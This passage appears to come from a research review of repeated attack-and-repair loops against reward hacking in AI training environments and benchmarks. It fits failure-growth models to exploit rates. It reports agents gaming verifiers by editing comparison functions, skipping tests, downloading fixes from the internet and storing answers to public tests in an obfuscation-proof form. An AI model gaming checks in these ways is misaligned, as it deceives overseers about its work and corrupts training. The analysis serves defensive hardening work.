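Isolation more than halved the success rate of attacks without code access before the loop had repaired anything. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without isolation, 33.3% of these attacks still succeeded after 15 iterations, slightly more than with isolation alone. Isolation did little against attackers that could read the code, because they can design output that satisfies the checks without doing the task.

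Each percentage is based on 306 attempts. When attackers had no access to the code, the number of successful attacks fell from 92 after isolation to 56, 40, 39 and 37. The drop over the last ten iterations was only three, which could easily be chance. When attackers had access to the code, the number fell by 30 over the same ten iterations, from 223 to 193. The loop was still removing weaknesses, but mostly ones that attackers without the code seldom used.

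The exploits that remained when Opus's success rate levelled off at about 12% may still have been patchable. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with an attacker that could not read the verifier's code, Opus's success rate levelled off at about 25%. Giving the loop's attacker access to the code halved this rate, and an even better attacker might have lowered it further.

Repeated searching also worked better than one large search. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task, then fixed all the exploited weaknesses at once. Afterwards, 24.5% of attacks without code access succeeded, about twice the rate after the full loop. Some weaknesses become visible only after a repair has blocked an easier route.

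In one task, for example, the agent had to repair an astronomy program. The fixer first added tests that the agent could not edit, but they relied on a comparison function that the agent could change. The fixer wrote a separate function, the attacker found a way to change that too, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests. Later attacks skipped tests or ended them early. After the full loop, all three attacks with code access failed, but all three succeeded against the version that the fixer had repaired only once, which still used the original comparison function.

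### Comparing the results with growth models

If each iteration counts as a unit of testing time, the attack success rate can serve as a proxy for failure intensity. The results without code access do not fit the Goel–Okumoto model, in which failure intensity falls exponentially towards zero. If the rate had kept falling as quickly as it did over the first two iterations, it would have been 0.7% by iteration 15 instead of 12.1%. Differences in how easily searchers find each exploit would explain the slowdown, as differences between faults do in ordinary programs.

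The results cannot show how the decline would continue. Two very different formulas, where t is the number of iterations, both fit:

- **Falling to a floor:** 12.3 + 17.8e^(−0.55t). Repair quickly removes one group of exploits and never affects the rest.
- **Power law:** 29(1 + t)^(−0.36). The rate keeps falling towards zero, but ever more slowly, as in Duane's model.

| Iteration | Measured | Falling to a floor | Power law |
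|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (isolated) | 30.1% | 30.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 13.4% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| 100 | not measured | 12.3% | 5.5% |

The floor formula fits the measurements more closely than the power law, but it has one more adjustable parameter. The power law misses no measurement by more than about two percentage points, and with 306 attempts, chance could move each of the last three measurements by nearly four points in either direction. By iteration 100, one formula predicts more than twice as many successful attacks as the other.

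The results with code access are consistent with even more divergent predictions. From iteration 2 onwards, the attack success rate fell almost linearly, by about one percentage point per iteration. The failure rate in the Jelinski–Moranda model falls in the same way, because every repair reduces it by the same amount. If this trend continued, the rate would reach zero at about iteration 75. But the power law 96(1 + t)^(−0.15) also fits the last three measurements to within half a percentage point and the others to within five points. It predicts that half of all attacks would still succeed at iteration 75.

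More measurements would help distinguish these formulas, but iterations are an imperfect measure of testing time. The attacker makes one to three attempts per iteration, the checks may reject the resulting patch, and the loop stops working on a task after three failures. Part of the levelling-off may come from tasks the loop had already stopped working on.

The curve is also an average over 102 environments, so a growth model fitted to it does not describe how any one of them improved. At iteration 15, all 37 successful attacks without code access came from 18 of the environments, where about two in every three attempts succeeded. A typical environment was therefore either well defended or still easy to exploit, and few would have had a success rate near the average of 12%.

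### Attack success is not a count of exploits

An attacker needs only one working exploit, so removing most of them may barely reduce its success. Suppose an attempt finds each remaining exploit with probability 30%, independently of the others. With m exploits left, the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^m:

| Exploits left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 51% |
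| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first five repairs lower the success rate by only 14 percentage points, while the last repair alone lowers it by 30.

In this simple model, the number of exploits is proportional to −ln(1 − p), where p is the attack success rate. Applying this to the Terminal Bench results suggests that 15 iterations removed about 64% of the exploits available to attackers without the code and about 69% of those available to attackers with it. The second curve looks much flatter mainly because it starts close to 100%. These estimates treat the tasks as alike when they were not, so they are a poor guide to the real number of exploits, but they do show that two very different curves can reflect a similar amount of repair.

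Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 53 KernelBench tasks. After isolation and repair, none of its attacks succeeded when it could not read the verifier's code, but 81% did when it could. The verifiers had the same weaknesses in both tests, so the attack success rate did not measure how many weaknesses remained.

The rate of exploitation can also rise without any new exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares standard tasks with harder versions that have the same weaknesses but take more work to complete honestly. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%. A developer who patched an environment while making its tasks harder could see little change in the rate even if the patches were working.

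### A hundred rounds of patching during training

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes an experiment in which the attacker learned from reward, unlike the attackers in the loops above. A model proposed strategies in simulated rule systems, and an AI simulator scored the outcomes. Whenever a loophole worked, the system wrote a rule against it into the model's instructions. Strategies that broke a rule received no reward.

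Five of the simulations ran for 100 rounds:

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 |
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 |

New loopholes kept appearing throughout, so by the count of discoveries patching had not converged.

These patches forbade particular strategies but left the simulator's scoring unchanged, so the model could earn reward again by finding a strategy with the same effect that the wording of the rules did not cover. The paper attributes the continuing exploitation to this. The experiment therefore resembles the case of the AI that its programmers tried to control with a growing list of forbidden drugs. It is much weaker evidence about a verifier whose developers correct the calculation that an exploit relies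 on.

The counts may also include several versions of one loophole, so counting distinct mechanisms instead might produce a curve that levels off. In the last round, no strategy passed in four of the five systems. The model may have been running out of loopholes, or the accumulated rules may have become too restrictive for almost any plan to pass.

The same paper reports that discovery levelled off sooner in 40 simulations that researchers had built around planted loopholes. This could suggest that real rule systems have more loopholes to find, although the measure used in the simulations has to level off eventually. It counts how many of a finite list of known fixes the model's loopholes matched. It levelled off at 52%, with nearly half of the list still unmatched.

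Planted and real loopholes also differed little on this measure. The first five strategies achieved 97% of the eventual coverage in the simulations set in fictional worlds and 93% in those based on real regulations. All the 100-round simulations were based on real regulations, so there is no equally long run with planted loopholes for comparison.

### Hundreds of fixes in one training run

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe patching on a much larger scale in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a language model in 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine copies. They audited 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions every one to three days, and made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories over the whole run.

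Zarov and colleagues give the total number of fixes but not their dates, so we can't tell whether fixes became rarer. Even a dated list would be hard to interpret, because they added environments during the run and changed how often the model practised in each one, while the model improved. A steady rate of fixes could have come from new environments, a model that had become better at finding exploits, or a large original supply of exploits.

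Many of the fixes did not concern exploits. Sixty repositories needed fixes because an environment revealed the reference answer or something close to it, but 49 needed them because sessions were crashing, and 34 because of grading errors or broken tasks. Counting all 305 as exploits would greatly exaggerate how many the model had found.

The account gives good evidence that patching one exploit can divert a model to a neighbouring one. In one group of programming tasks, agents could find the correct fix in the project's stored history. After Zarov and colleagues removed the history, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The developers then restricted which websites and files the agents could reach.

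In another environment, agents had to write a compiler. To catch programs that merely stored the answers to public tests, the verifier renamed variables and changed the spacing in those tests. One agent stored the answers in a form that these changes did not affect and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. More thorough rewriting of the tests made the stored answers fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues say the complete solution is to generate new tests for every attempt. They found that a fix lasted when it enforced the property the task was supposed to have, instead of blocking one way of violating it.

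Hardening caused problems here too, because some checks blocked legitimate programs. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend measuring false alarms in actual training sessions. They also found many kinds of exploit in the model's behaviour before anyone noticed them in the code, which supports searching for exploits with the model being trained.

### Short repairs and later attackers

Some of the largest reported improvements come from experiments too short to test convergence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that the share of exploited tasks fell from 6.5% to 0.8% after developers restricted file access, protected the scoring process and made other changes. Honest performance hardly changed, with 83.2% of tasks solved before and 82.8% after. But this was a single round of hardening, so it shows that the changes worked on the exploits these models were using, not whether further rounds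 would find fewer exploits. The paper predicts diminishing returns from hardening as models improve, unless developers keep updating their defences.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an AI attacker to find 219 weaknesses in ten collections of agent tasks. They then alternated attacks and repairs on four of the collections, and the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10% in all four. Two of them, which test web browsing and desktop software use, had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds.

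This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to finish patching, but Wang and colleagues chose collections without fatal design flaws. The result suggests that a few rounds of patching can defeat a particular attacker when the basic design is sound, but it does not show what a stronger attacker would find afterwards.

Rajan ran such a test on SWE-bench Pro V2, a collection of programming tasks. Its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours on the previous version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attacked 100 sampled tasks from the new version, once without access to the tests and once with it, and found exploits in 23. Rajan gives no comparable figure for the previous version, so the result does not show how much the maintainers had improved the benchmark.

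*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which agents attempt the task again after each patch, and the same checks that found the first exploit are applied to the new attempts. It notes that weaknesses that were harmless when developers created a task may become exploitable as agents improve.
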